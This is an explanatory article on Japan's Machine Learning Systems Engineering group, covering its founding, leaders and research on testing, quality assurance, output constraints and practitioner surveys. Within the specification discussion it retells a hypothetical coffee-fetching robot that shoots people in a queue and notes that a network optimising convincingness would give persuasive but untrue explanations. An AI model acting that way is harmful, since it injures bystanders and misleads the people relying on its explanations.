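# The founders and leaders of Japan's Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE) and their research

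## How MLSE began and who has led it, 2017 to 2026

The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE; in Japanese, *kikai gakushu kogaku kenkyukai*) is a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST). It studies how to specify, test and operate software built with machine learning. MLSE is one of eight groups on JSSST's list, *各研究会の紹介* ("Introducing the special interest groups"), which also includes groups for programming languages, multi-agent systems and dependable systems.

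The meetings that led to MLSE began in 2017, and it became a JSSST group in 2018. Four people stand out among its leaders. Hiroshi Maruyama, a computer scientist with a long career in industry, was president of JSSST when the meetings began. Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka were software engineering researchers at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Takeo Imai, of the company Idein, later became MLSE's chair.

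### A converter built twice

MLSE's organisers start from a distinction between two ways of making software. Maruyama illustrated it with a small example on 8 December 2017, at a workshop held by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public research funder. The full talk appears in JST's *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("A paradigm shift to machine-learning-based system development").

To write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, a programmer ordinarily states the requirement, recalls the known formula F = 1.8C + 32, and refines it step by step into code. Maruyama's (丸山) slides for a later lecture on the role of computer science, *コンピュータサイエンスの役割*, show the result, a function that only computes 1.8*c + 32.0. This is deductive development, in which a person writes down the rule and the program applies it.

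The other way, inductive development, needs no formula because an algorithm derives the behaviour from examples that people supply. The developer reads a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer from time to time and notes the pairs as training data, perhaps 10 and 50 on a cool morning and 25 and 77 in the afternoon. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters of a very flexible function, almost without human help, until the function closely reproduces the pairs.

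Maruyama advised using the deductive approach wherever people understand the problem well enough to model it, as they do with temperature conversion, and deep learning where the model is too complicated to write down. Anyone can check the conversion formula once and rely on it at every temperature, but the trained converter is based only on example readings, so its developer can promise less. Maruyama warned that such functions work well close to their examples, are almost useless far from them, and can never be guaranteed completely correct.

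Most real products mix the two. Fukushima, the JST researcher who opened the workshop, described a system that alerts an administrator when something goes wrong. A programmer can write the condition as a rule, such as a sensor reading above 90 degrees, or an algorithm can learn the boundary between normal and abnormal from many samples of each. In both versions, ordinary program code sends the alert. MLSE focused on such machine-learning systems, in which training on data produces at least one part and programmers usually write the rest.

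### From a meetup to a society group

Maruyama's talk in December 2017 is also the best early account of how the group came about. That August, Maruyama and others had held a workshop on how developers could reuse trained models, at the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI in Melbourne. A meetup on "machine learning × software engineering" followed in November, and its results were presented at a software engineering workshop in December. When Maruyama spoke, the organisers had secured their own session at the January 2018 winter workshop of the software engineering group of the Information Processing Society of Japan, another of the country's computing societies. He did not name the meetup's other organisers.

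The JST workshop was somewhat separate from this series. JST's strategy centre advises the government on research policy, and it had invited five speakers to help it judge whether machine learning called for a new methodology of system development. Two of them gave overviews, Maruyama from the perspective of machine learning and Shin Nakajima, a professor at NII, from that of software engineering. Nakajima recalled asking several specialists, about two years earlier, how they debugged deep learning programs. He was surprised that they did nothing a software engineer would recognise as checking a program for correctness. JST concluded that companies were worried about contracts and product liability and saw no solutions. Software engineering researchers had started to organise, while AI researchers were paying little attention to development methods as such. Fukushima credited Maruyama with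 proposing to establish a "machine learning engineering" as the counterpart of software engineering, and the new group took that phrase as its Japanese name.

Sources date MLSE's founding to 2017 or 2018, depending on the event. Maruyama's *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, the abstract of a keynote from December 2022, dates the start of the "community" to 2017. In *編集にあたって* ("From the editors", 2019), Maruyama (丸山) and a co-editor from IBM Japan, 野ヶ山, date its formal start as a JSSST group to 2018, without giving a month. Neither text describes how JSSST reached the decision, so neither shows whether Maruyama's presidency of the society contributed to the quick admission.

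Ishikawa explained the group's aims to a journalist in *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学*, an article in the September 2018 issue of NII Today, the institute's magazine. He said that engineers in companies no longer shared a sense of how much checking a product needed before release, and that they could not tell a customer in advance how accurate a trained system would be. MLSE would act as a facilitator for them. It planned study meetings, introductions to research from abroad and special issues of magazines, and Ishikawa expected most participants to be company engineers and researchers.

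In an essay on the back page of the same issue, Yoshioka wrote that more than 70 percent of participants came from companies, whereas company people had been leaving the ordinary software engineering community. He added that because the group was so young, it mostly collected and sorted problems from practice. Masashi Sugiyama, who directed the AI research centre of the national institute RIKEN, had attended a meeting as a guest and told NII's interviewer that he was struck by the enthusiasm in the room. He noted that his own centre employed few software engineering researchers.

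One of the promised magazine issues appeared in January 2019. Leading members of MLSE wrote the articles for the Information Processing Society's journal, under headings that covered the aims of the field, development and operation environments, testing and verification, security and privacy, human interfaces, and project management. In 野ヶ山 and 丸山's view, programmers had faced comparable trouble half a century earlier, when projects overran and delivered poor software, and had overcome it by developing software engineering.

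### The first international workshop

By the end of 2018 MLSE had found a partner abroad in SEMLA (Software Engineering for Machine-Learning Applications), a Canadian initiative that Giuliano Antoniol and Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal had founded. SEMLA's first symposium had brought together machine learning and software engineering experts to discuss much the same questions as MLSE, including the rift between the two communities. On 3 December MLSE hosted both founders at a seminar at NII, which TECH PLAY's *機械学習とソフトウェア工学セミナー* (2018) announced publicly. The next day the two groups met again in Nara for iMLSE-18, the 1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering, held alongside the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference.

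Ishikawa, Khomh, Yoshioka and Antoniol organised the workshop, two from each country. They received three papers, sent each to at least three reviewers, and accepted two (Ishikawa, Khomh and colleagues, 2018, *Summary of iMLSE-18*). One presented a simplified way to evaluate how additional training affects a deep neural network. Maruyama wrote the other, on guaranteeing that a network's outputs stay within permitted limits. Two shorter position talks followed, one by Imai, and Jianjun Zhao of Kyushu University gave the invited lecture on testing deep learning systems. In the closing discussion, Susumu Tokumoto of Fujitsu, Hideto Ogawa of Hitachi and Maruyama of Preferred Networks each described problems from industry's perspective.

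The organisers' main finding was that the participants had "no common consensus" on several basic matters, including how the new field differed from classical software engineering and what the nature of machine learning made possible or impossible. People argued at length about why existing methods would not carry over. The finding rests on the organisers' impression of one day, without a survey or a count of opinions. Ishikawa and colleagues also remarked that many in the audience were new to the area, so some of the disagreement may have been due to unfamiliarity. The organisers themselves had a clear position, though the participants as a group did not share it. On the workshop's website, *1st International Workshop on Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (iMLSE 2018), they traced the difficulties to the shift from deductive to inductive construction and called the resulting systems "intrinsically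 imperfect".

The two-page summary is in volume 2809 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, *Evidence-based Security and Privacy and Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (Yoshioka, Washizaki and colleagues, 2021), which came out only in February 2021. The volume covers the MLSE workshop and a security workshop held in Nara on the same day. Yoshioka submitted it for publication and is listed first among the editors of both parts.

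### Who held the chair

NII identified Ishikawa as chair (*shusa*) of MLSE in September 2018, during the group's first year. JSSST names Imai as chair in its published list of groups, so the position changed hands at some point after September 2018. The list gives only one name for each group, with no date or terms of office, so it is unclear when the handover happened, whether anyone else served between the two, and who was chair in 2026.

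Maruyama is documented as president of the parent society during the founding period. Yoshioka wrote in September 2018 that he was helping to run the community, and within three months he was co-organising its first international workshop, so he was one of the people who ran MLSE from its first official year. No comparable evidence shows that he helped call the November 2017 meetup, so the documents don't support calling him a founder in the strict sense.

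A steering committee runs the group together with the chair, at least in recent years. Its rules are attached to *MLSE WG開設申請書* (丸山, 2024), the standard form on which Maruyama, the former president of the society, applied to open a working group on new forms of optimisation. A working group must have a goal it can plausibly reach within three years. The committee reviews each group annually, at MLSE's summer camp, and may close it if results are missing. It gives a new group no money in its first financial year. Maruyama's group began in December 2024 and proposed a session for the 2025 summer camp, so he was still active in MLSE about eight years after the first meetup.

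### Four careers

Maruyama first programmed in 1975, on a minicomputer at his high school, and went on to study information science at the Tokyo Institute of Technology when few Japanese universities taught it. His master's work was on natural language understanding. From 1983 to 2009 he worked at IBM's Tokyo research laboratory on machine translation, handwriting recognition, the data format XML and security, and he directed the laboratory for the last three of those years. From 2011 to 2016 he was a professor at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics. In April 2016 he joined Preferred Networks, a Tokyo deep learning company, as chief strategy officer. By 2022 he was a fellow there and also held posts at the consumer goods maker Kao and the University of Tokyo. His most recent slides, *人工知能研究の今までとこれから* ("AI research so far and from here on"), list him as a senior researcher at the university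 and a senior adviser to Preferred Networks. The order of these jobs matters for MLSE because he had worked in conventional computer science for a quarter of a century, and then in statistics, before he moved into the deep learning business.

Ishikawa specialises in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify a system and prove properties of the specification, and in the automatic generation of tests. He was an associate professor at NII when he chaired MLSE and is now a full professor there. According to Ishikawa Lab's *Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering*, he has led two completed projects, one on making the formal method Event-B easier to apply and one on engineering methods for machine-learning systems, and has co-led a third on testing and repairing automated driving software.

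Yoshioka was also an associate professor at NII, in the same research division as Ishikawa, and worked on software engineering and security. JST's *高信頼な機械学習応用システムによる価値創造* ("Creating value through highly reliable machine learning systems") describes a project led by Yoshioka, which JST selected in 2018, to establish machine learning engineering as a discipline. His partners were the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a company, Lifematics. The project team overlapped with MLSE. QAML (2019), a poster from the following year, lists Yoshioka as the project's leader and Ishikawa as a member, and presents MLSE's meetings as part of the project's community work. The project documents and the workshop proceedings place Yoshioka at NII but don't record his later posts.

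The evidence for Imai's path to the chair comes mainly from MLSE itself. At iMLSE-18 he spoke about deep learning compilers, which translate a trained network into a form that particular hardware can run, and about what it should mean for the original and the translation to be equivalent. By April 2022 he was one of the group's organisers. Kobayashi and Imai (2022), a digest of messages from MLSE's online workspace, includes his invitation to "MLSE Early Birds", a mentoring event linked to that year's summer camp for people who wanted to submit papers to international conferences. JSSST lists him under Idein, but neither its list nor the workshop programme names his earlier employers.

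## Hiroshi Maruyama's case for an engineering of machine learning, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 companies complained that they could not find enough AI specialists, and the usual answer was to train more. Maruyama thought that answer incomplete, and explained why in the December 2017 talk that JST printed in full. In the 1960s IBM released the System/360, a mainframe so powerful that almost nobody could write software for it. Programmers then worked in assembly language, writing out a processor's instructions one by one, and few people had the skill. This "software crisis" gave rise to software engineering. Maruyama said FORTRAN and object-oriented programming followed, though FORTRAN came out in 1957, several years before the System/360.

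Maruyama believed machine learning had reached a similar stage. A more complex model reproduces its training data better, but past some point it does worse on data it has not seen, and finding that point was still an art. The work was also exploratory, so customers did not know what to expect and often stopped after a first trial. Tani of the electronics company NEC, who spoke later that day, reported the same trouble. NEC signed one contract for a trial, then negotiated a second for the real system, and the second negotiation rarely went smoothly. When a listener asked whether the field needed more people, Maruyama agreed, but said someone first had to work out how to teach them. He thought it was no use just showing them how to operate Chainer, the deep learning software of his company, Preferred Networks.

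Two months later, Maruyama turned the idea into a list of questions in a set of slides, *Impact of Deep Learning on our Society* (2018). He asked how a developer should translate requirements into training data, and what should replace the regression test, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. He also asked how operators can notice that the relationship a model learned has drifted since training.

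### Three limits of learning from data

Maruyama's case for a separate discipline depends on three limits that he attributed to all statistical machine learning. One is that a trained model predicts the future from the past, so it works only while both follow the same probability distribution. He mentioned that Sugiyama, the RIKEN director, was researching ways to relax this condition, but he treated it as basically binding.

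Even when the distribution stays the same, a model is unreliable far from its training examples, as the trained temperature converter was. People sometimes asked Maruyama for a deep learning system that would handle emergencies, and he told them it was impossible. He said the term "artificial intelligence" led them to expect flashes of insight and quick improvisation.

He considered the third limit the most important. Training data are a random sample, so any training set may misrepresent the distribution behind it. A die rolled 100 times could come up one every time, though the chance is only about 1 in 10^78. He therefore ruled out a guarantee of 100 percent. Nakajima, the NII software engineer who spoke next, reached a similar conclusion. He said that uncertainty remains in ordinary development because people stop analysing at some point to save money, and that more effort would reduce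 it. In machine learning, he said, developers see only the sample and never the distribution, so effort cannot remove the uncertainty.

Maruyama's remarks about insight and improvisation describe the systems of 2017, when he also agreed with a questioner that deep learning alone was unlikely to produce anything like human intelligence. By 2026, models built on deep learning could finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The second limit therefore rules out much less than he supposed, probably in part because developers now train on such broad data that fewer requests differ greatly from every training example. The other two limits are statistical and apply however capable the model is, because the world can still change after training and a finite sample cannot prove that a model never errs.

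He did anticipate one part of this. In the workshop's closing discussion, he praised systems that use a neural network to guide a conventional search. His examples were the Go program AlphaGo and early experiments in theorem proving, where the network suggests which branch to try next and ordinary logic checks each step, so a bad suggestion wastes time but does not produce a false theorem.

### Reusing trained models

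Reuse was the first of three themes that Maruyama proposed for the new discipline. Developers can copy a trained model like any other program. They can also fine-tune it, training it further on a little extra data to suit a slightly different field. Both methods require access to the model's internals.

Two other methods need only its outputs. In an ensemble, a developer averages the answers of several models for the same task. Maruyama said that in theory the average outperforms the individual models. (For squared error, the ensemble's error is no greater than the average error of its models, but the best single model may still beat it.) In distillation, someone sends their own data to another company's model and uses the answers as labels to train a new model. The new model performs much like the old one but has completely different internals. Maruyama said there was no consensus on whether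 this counts as copying.

Tani doubted that contracts could solve the problem, because an owner might never find out that someone had distilled or fine-tuned a model. Fujiyoshi, a robotics professor at Chubu University, suggested keeping a traceable record of the data and training behind each model, much as a shopper can use a label to trace a vegetable to its field. He also proposed a hidden watermark that would survive fine-tuning. Maruyama reported on two file formats, NNEF and ONNX, that would let developers train a model with one company's software and run it with another's. The formats make legitimate reuse easier but don't settle who owns a distilled model.

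### The car that never moves

Preferred Networks had built a demonstration in which cars learned to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards and penalties. If the developers made the penalty for a collision infinite, the car did not move. A human programmer takes it for granted that a car should go somewhere, but a training algorithm only maximises its score, so the developers must put a number on the value of moving.

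Suppose a trip earns 1 point and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision. The car gains by driving only if the penalty for a collision is below a million points. If the penalty is infinite, any chance of a collision, however small, makes standing still the better choice. Whoever sets the penalty is therefore deciding how much risk to accept for a trip.

Some specialists JST interviewed before the workshop said that nobody could write strict requirements for machine-learning systems. Maruyama disagreed, at least for systems that optimise something. He argued that these need stricter requirements than ordinary software, because programmers had always filled the gaps in a specification with common sense. He retold a story from the Melbourne workshop in which a robot sent out for coffee finds a queue at Starbucks and, because nobody has told it not to, shoots everyone in the queue and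 brings back the coffee.

Maruyama conceded that this remedy, writing down everything people care about, probably amounts to the frame problem, the long-standing AI problem of specifying all that matters in an open-ended situation. He expected it to be manageable in a closed world such as Go but probably not in an open one. Sato of the data analysis company BrainPad replied that many business uses are narrow enough to specify. A shop that recommends products based on what customers buy together, for example, can state its requirement clearly.

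In a later essay, *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), Maruyama extended the point from engineers to the public. He wrote that people like to believe a car can be both completely safe and useful, but optimisation forces them to choose a trade-off. He saw the same effect in a statement on fairness that MLSE and two other research groups issued in late 2019. To build a fair hiring system, people must decide whether fairness means ignoring an applicant's sex or having similar proportions of women among applicants and recruits.

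His treatment of explanations is weaker. In 2017 he pointed out that a neural network is an ordinary computer program, so anyone can reproduce its calculation exactly, and that people who ask for an explanation want a convincing one. He suggested that if someone could define convincingness as a number, a network could learn to maximise it. But by the logic of his own car example, such a network would learn to produce convincing explanations whether or not they were true. The essay uses a stricter definition from Gilpin and colleagues, which requires an explanation to be complete as well as understandable, and acknowledges that the two requirements conflict.

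### A quality argument from held-out data

People always asked Maruyama about quality assurance, and engineers of embedded systems tended to decide against deep learning once they heard that nobody could guarantee it would be 100 percent correct. He replied that conventional software is not 100 percent correct either, so he saw no great difference between the two. Careful teams follow a V-shaped process, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing, but by his estimate their programs still contain an average of about one bug per 1,000 lines. He cited a website's figure of about 0.4 per 1,000 lines for bugs found after release, and said the figures for safety-critical software were similar.

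He then said that people judge conventional software mostly by process quality, such as how much reviewing a team did during development. He called this very indirect, because it describes how people made the program rather than what it does.

Maruyama argued that a tester can measure a trained model as a product in itself, provided the developers have never seen the test data. Developers usually train on one set of examples, check the result on a second, adjust the settings and repeat. The second set therefore also shapes the model, and the model's score on it is too high. Someone must reserve a third set before training starts and keep it secret. Maruyama remarked that even deep learning researchers were sometimes careless about this. If an independent body held the secret data and did the scoring, it could measure product quality objectively, and more directly than is now usual for ordinary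 software.

In the discussion he compared the idea to Japan's public programme of car safety tests. Testers can crash only a few cars and must assume that the rest are alike, whereas with software, he said, they can inspect everything. He was right about copies, since every copy of a program is identical, but testers cannot try every situation in which people will use it, so they have to test a sample.

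A tester can calculate how much such a sample proves. Suppose a model runs on 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is just under 0.1 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. A single failure would raise that bound to about 0.16 percent. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million cases without a failure.

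That test measures how often the model fails, which a count of review meetings does not, but the result holds only if the cases match actual use. In NII Today's *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018), Ichiro Satoh of NII gave the example of a self-driving car trained on country roads, which may run very well there but cause an accident in the city. Suppose the 3,000 cases all come from country roads, while a tenth of actual trips are in the city and the model fails on 5 percent of those. City failures alone would then affect 0.5 percent of all trips, five times the bound the tester reported. The cases must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames from one drive are not.

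Maruyama's own first limit makes this a permanent problem. An independent body's test data come from the past, just as training data do. Keeping the data secret prevents developers from tuning to the test, but the data still become outdated as the world changes. Sato told the workshop that a supplier of predictions has to say how long an accuracy figure will hold, perhaps a month or a year, because accuracy falls as conditions change. A test result of this kind therefore needs an expiry date or regular renewal.

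The comparison with conventional software is also flawed because it mixes two different measures. Lecture slides on software reliability from Colorado State University (2025) distinguish defect density, the number of defects per 1,000 lines of code, from failure intensity, the rate at which failures occur while a program runs. Maruyama's 0.4 is a defect density. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 40 known bugs, but some might cause trouble every day and others never. A model's error rate counts failures per use, so the two figures cannot show that deep learning is about as reliable as conventional software. They support only his more modest point that neither is perfect. Testers could also run conventional programs on secret cases drawn from actual use, so direct measurement is not unique to machine learning.

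Maeda, who managed a research programme at JST, objected that the problem was not new. Machines had been reading handwritten postcodes for years, and suppliers delivered them on the basis of, say, 99.9 percent accuracy on benchmark data, though everyone knew they made mistakes. Maruyama agreed that the problem was old but said the difficulty was getting customers to accept it. Fukushima, who had once developed such postal readers, explained that they satisfied their users because huge volumes of real mail passed through every day, so staff could see the average performance and the occasional failures for themselves. Maruyama's proposal suits products like this, which have clear right answers and a steady supply of realistic cases. It suits self-driving cars less well, because the rarest situations matter most.

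### Nakajima's three kinds of quality

Nakajima also wanted independent evaluation, but he doubted that a single score would be enough. In his interview with NII Today, he divided quality into three kinds. Product quality means that the programs are reliable and free of bugs. Service quality means that the model's answers meet expectations. Platform quality concerns the continuing work, much of it human, of judging results, adjusting the data and training again. Maruyama used "product quality" for what he proposed to measure with held-out data, which is mostly service quality in Nakajima's scheme.

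Nakajima explained platform quality using the example of a program trained to read handwritten numerals from 1 to 10. Someone enters a Chinese numeral and gets a wrong answer. The developers may decide that they should have included Chinese numerals, and retrain the program. Or they may decide that the user was wrong to enter one, and restrict how people may use the program. Someone has to choose between these responses, because a test score doesn't show which is right.

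A score also does not show where a fault is. Nakajima said that a correct algorithm can give strange answers after training on odd data, and that a faulty one can give answers that look right. A model could pass Maruyama's test even though its training program contained a bug that would do damage the next time someone used the program. Nakajima also noted in a 2018 poster that people often use machine learning because they do not know the right answer, which leaves a tester with nothing to compare the output with.

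Besides scoring models, his evaluation body would therefore check their resistance to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake), make the conditions of use clear and identify who is responsible for a failure. At the workshop he also called for graded levels, as in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer security, because an advertising system and a car need different standards. But in a note he sent JST afterwards, he warned that Common Criteria evaluators reportedly vary widely in skill and that the weaker ones do little more than check documents. An independent body can therefore end up relying on the indirect evidence that Maruyama wanted to replace.

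### Keeping outputs inside a permitted region

Maruyama's third limit rules out a guarantee that a model's answers are always right, but not weaker guarantees. A robot's controller may sometimes choose a poor movement, for example, but its designers may still want to be sure that it never commands one beyond the joint's range. *Guaranteeing Deep Neural Network Outputs in a Feasible Region*, Maruyama's paper for the 2018 workshop in Nara, addresses this problem. The feasible region is the set of outputs that satisfy the stated constraints. Testing cannot provide the guarantee, because a model that meets the constraints in 3,000 test cases could still violate them in the next.

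One way to obtain it is to build the constraint into the network. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method close to Maruyama's idea. It is easy to keep each of a network's outputs between −1 and 1 by replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. A fixed formula then converts that range into the permitted one. If a joint may turn between 20 and 60 degrees, the formula is 40 + 20u, where u is the network's output. The result always stays between 20 and 60, whatever the network has learned.

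When a network has several outputs, the limits on one often depend on the others, and the permitted region can have an awkward shape. The 2022 method uses a "gauge map", which stretches or shrinks a simple box along straight lines from its centre until it fits the region exactly. Each point in the box then corresponds to one permitted output, so the network can still produce all of them. The region may also depend on the system's current state. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, had already proposed a network that takes the constraint as an extra input, so it can obey a different one each time.

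The main alternative is to let the network answer freely and then move any forbidden answer to a permitted one. *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks with Output Hard Constraints* (2023) compares the two approaches and notes that moving answers afterwards puts all the forbidden ones on the edge of the permitted region, which can make training harder.

The guarantee is narrow no matter how the designers obtain it. Someone must be able to write down the region of permitted outputs, and the 2022 method also requires that region to be convex, with no dents or holes. A permitted output can still be wrong. For example, a car may turn its wheels by an allowable angle and leave the road. The method offers almost nothing for an image classifier, because every label is permitted and the only question is which one is correct. It works best for machines with known physical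 limits, which people can write as rules, leaving the choice within them to training.

### From certificates to continuous checking

By June 2021 Maruyama was describing the two ways of making software as more alike. In a talk at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics, *ものづくりとソフトウェア* ("Manufacturing and software"), he distinguished programs that people write from programs that people search for. Fitting a straight line to data involves searching for two numbers, and training a deep network for vastly more. He pointed out that many conventional programmers already work in a similar way. In test-driven development they write a failing test, then the least code that passes it, and the growing collection of tests takes the place of a specification.

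The comparison links machine learning to a respectable method, but it also shows a weakness the two share. As Maruyama said, tests only approximate a specification, and a program that passes them all may still do the wrong thing in a case they don't cover.

The same talk covered practices that deal with part of this weakness after release. Software companies offer a new version to a few users first, compare versions in randomised trials and deliberately cause faults in working systems to see whether they recover. Amazon was releasing software more than 1,000 times an hour in 2012. These practices suit a changing world better than a single test before launch because each release produces new evidence from actual use. They also expose some users to failures, which a recommendation service can tolerate more easily than a carmaker can.

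Maruyama looked back on MLSE's work in an hour-long keynote on 7 December 2022. He described the group's original purpose as working out which existing software engineering practices apply to machine-learning systems and what practices are missing. According to its abstract, the keynote would review what the group had and had not achieved, but the abstract does not include his conclusions. It lists the areas the group had worked on, including requirements, testing, tools, operation and management. Four of these areas were already headings on his February 2018 slides, so the agenda had changed little in almost five years.

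## Fuyuki Ishikawa on uncertainty, evidence and testing, 2018 to 2026

Maruyama's secret test data can measure a model only after someone has built it, but a customer has to decide whether to pay before then. Ishikawa started from this problem. In a September 2018 interview with NII Today, while he chaired MLSE, he compared machine learning with software that calculates taxes or stores staff records. For such software, developer and client could discuss the system's value, work out a cost and sign a contract. That approach fails for machine learning because nobody can say how accurate a system will be before it is trained.

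Companies usually paid for a trial first, as NEC's customers did, but Ishikawa thought trials proved less than people hoped. Some companies put too much effort into them, and a model that works well on trial data may not work well on real data. Some engineers began to worry only after a trial had succeeded, because the client could still complain that the system was not accurate enough.

Ishikawa proposed two remedies. The first was for engineers to combine trained parts with conventional ones and protect the most critical functions with written rules. For example, a trained model might choose a car's speed on a bend while a hand-written rule caps it. The second was for users and the people who fund development to accept that a trained system will sometimes be wrong. He feared that otherwise the first accidents with self-driving cars would bring an overreaction and excessive regulation.

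The second remedy, as he put it in 2018, is incomplete. People can hardly agree to a level of risk that nobody can state, so the consensus he wanted depends on evidence about how often a system fails and in what circumstances. He also said that the great attraction of machine learning was that it could do vague things people cannot put into words. That vagueness makes the result hard to check. Most of his later work on machine learning is about producing evidence of failures despite this difficulty.

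### What 278 practitioners found difficult

In June and July 2018 Ishikawa and Yoshioka surveyed people who had worked on machine-learning systems in practice. They advertised the web form through MLSE, software engineering research groups, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, mailing lists for data scientists, and social media. They analysed the 278 valid responses in *How do engineers perceive difficulties in engineering of machine-learning systems?* (2019).

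According to the QAML poster, which summarises some of the results, 31 percent of respondents worked in manufacturing, 23 percent in the software industry and 23 percent in information services. By job, 34 percent were in research and development and 26 percent in software development. Only 2 percent, about six people, worked in quality control or assurance.

The questionnaire covered eight activities, including decisions with customers, collecting training data, testing, debugging and project management. Respondents judged how far existing practice still applied to each. The strongest answer was that earlier ways of thinking hardly worked any more and fundamentally different ones were needed. A milder answer was that the thinking still applied but the methods and tools were immature. For testing and quality assurance, 40 percent chose the strongest answer. Ishikawa and Tokumoto reported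 this result in their 2019 article 機械学習応用システムのテストと検証 ("Testing and verification of machine-learning systems"), in the Information Processing Society's special issue.

Making decisions with customers was the main concern in the survey. In conventional projects, developers and customers analyse and specify requirements at the start and inspect the product at the end. Ishikawa and Yoshioka, quoted in Vogelsang and Borg's *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), explained that this sequence breaks down because of "the impossibility of prior estimation or assurance of achievable accuracy". The survey supported what Ishikawa told NII Today about contracts.

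Respondents also marked which qualities had mattered in their projects and which they expected to matter in future ones.

| Quality | Mattered in past projects (%) | Expected to matter in future (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing or explainable output | 71.0 | 64.7 |
| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| Appeal, interest and variety of output | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3 | 43.9 |
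| Safety | 16.3 | 26.4 |
| Security | 11.4 | 23.0 |
| Privacy | 10.2 | 17.5 |

Explainability came first by a wide margin in both columns. Long-term maintenance rose the most, by almost 17 points, which suggests that many respondents had built systems but had not yet kept one running for years.

The 278 respondents chose to answer, and nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. The 40 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way in a random sample, but that margin doesn't apply here. MLSE existed because old methods seemed to be failing, so its followers were probably more willing than other engineers to say so. The survey therefore can't show what share of Japanese engineers held this view. It is better evidence that these difficulties existed and, to some extent, of how they ranked, since the same people rated every activity. The sample included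 only six quality specialists, though, and the ranking could change with more of them.

Later surveys outside Japan had the same weakness but produced similar results. Practitioners in the international survey *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) considered understanding the problem and its requirements the most complex stage of a project. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (2024) found that about 72 percent of 71 respondents had difficulty managing customers' expectations. The Brazilian researchers could not draw a random sample because nobody yet knows the makeup of the whole population of such practitioners. The agreement across countries makes it less likely that MLSE's membership alone produced the 2018 result.

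### Testing without an answer key

Ishikawa and Susumu Tokumoto, the Fujitsu researcher who had spoken in Nara, explained why trained models are so hard to test. A conventional program that fails a test has a bug, but a wrong answer from a trained model may come from a bug or be one of the errors that everyone expected. Checking more cases also takes a lot of work, because someone has to mark every pedestrian in every image first. Testers of conventional software can run huge numbers of random inputs and look for crashes, but a trained model almost never crashes.

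One method they described, metamorphic testing, does not require knowing the correct outputs. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks for that effect. Suppose a shop's system ranks three products for a customer, and nobody can say whether the ranking is right. If the tester removes the first product from the purchase data and runs the system again, the second and third should each move up a place. The tester can repeat this with any plausible purchase history.

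A tester can add artificial rain or fog to a camera image and check that a driving model's predicted steering angle hardly changes. In the version that Ishikawa and Tokumoto cited, the square of the change must not exceed the model's mean squared error on its training data. If that error is 4 squared degrees, a change from 10 to 11 degrees passes because its square is 1, and a change from 10 to 13 degrees fails because its square is 9. A model that makes the same wrong prediction for both images would still pass, so the test can find inconsistency but cannot prove that the steering is correct.

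Ishikawa and Tokumoto were also cautious about neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Researchers used this measure widely, but the two pointed out that the field had not agreed on whether high coverage meant sufficient testing. Companies had hardly tried any of these methods on their own data.

Ishikawa and Tokumoto also found that engineers disagreed about testing with held-out data, which Maruyama had recommended. Some would use such data only once, because even a secret test set shapes the model if developers can repeat the test. Others disliked setting aside good data that could have improved the training. They wrote that these were still individual engineers' convictions, with no evidence on which policy worked better.

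They advised monitoring the inputs as well as the model's performance after release. When accuracy falls, a change in the range or distribution of the inputs helps engineers trace the cause. If a system keeps training itself on new data, its owners also have to select and test that data automatically, because bad examples can produce a bad model without anyone noticing.

### The image recogniser in fog

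Safety engineers write a dependability argument to explain why a system is fit for use, since test results alone do not. The argument breaks a top claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In *Continuous Argument Engineering* (2018), a paper for the ASSURE workshop on assurance cases, Ishikawa and Yutaka Matsuno examined how this method is affected when one component is a trained model. Nobody can deduce how such a component will behave on untested inputs, so they proposed accepting that uncertainty and continuing to analyse and update the argument while the system is in use.

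The QAML poster illustrates the idea with an image recogniser. The top claim is that the recogniser is reliable in the situations where it is known to be weak. Experimental results and an analysis of operational data support a smaller claim about images of foggy situations. The diagram leaves another part open because the developers don't yet know every weakness. A further claim is that someone continuously assesses whether the division into situations is still valid.

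The evidence for the fog claim depends on knowing which images show fog. In a related design from 2018, Ishikawa recorded attributes for each test image, such as sunrise or cloudy weather, along with the source of each attribute and the level of confidence in it. The poster's example is a set of 2,000 images labelled misty with medium confidence, based on a weather report. By the same arithmetic as for Maruyama's secret test, 2,000 independent misty images without a failure would put the failure rate in mist below about 0.15 percent. But a weather report covers a whole district, so some of the images may show clear streets. If a fifth of them did, only 1,600 would have tested the claim, and the bound would rise to about 0.19 percent.

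The division itself is weaker than any single piece of evidence. In a conventional program, the division can follow from the code. If a program has one branch for metric units and one for imperial units, a reviewer can read it and see that there is no third branch. But the list of a recogniser's weak situations comes from experience, and nothing proves that it is complete.

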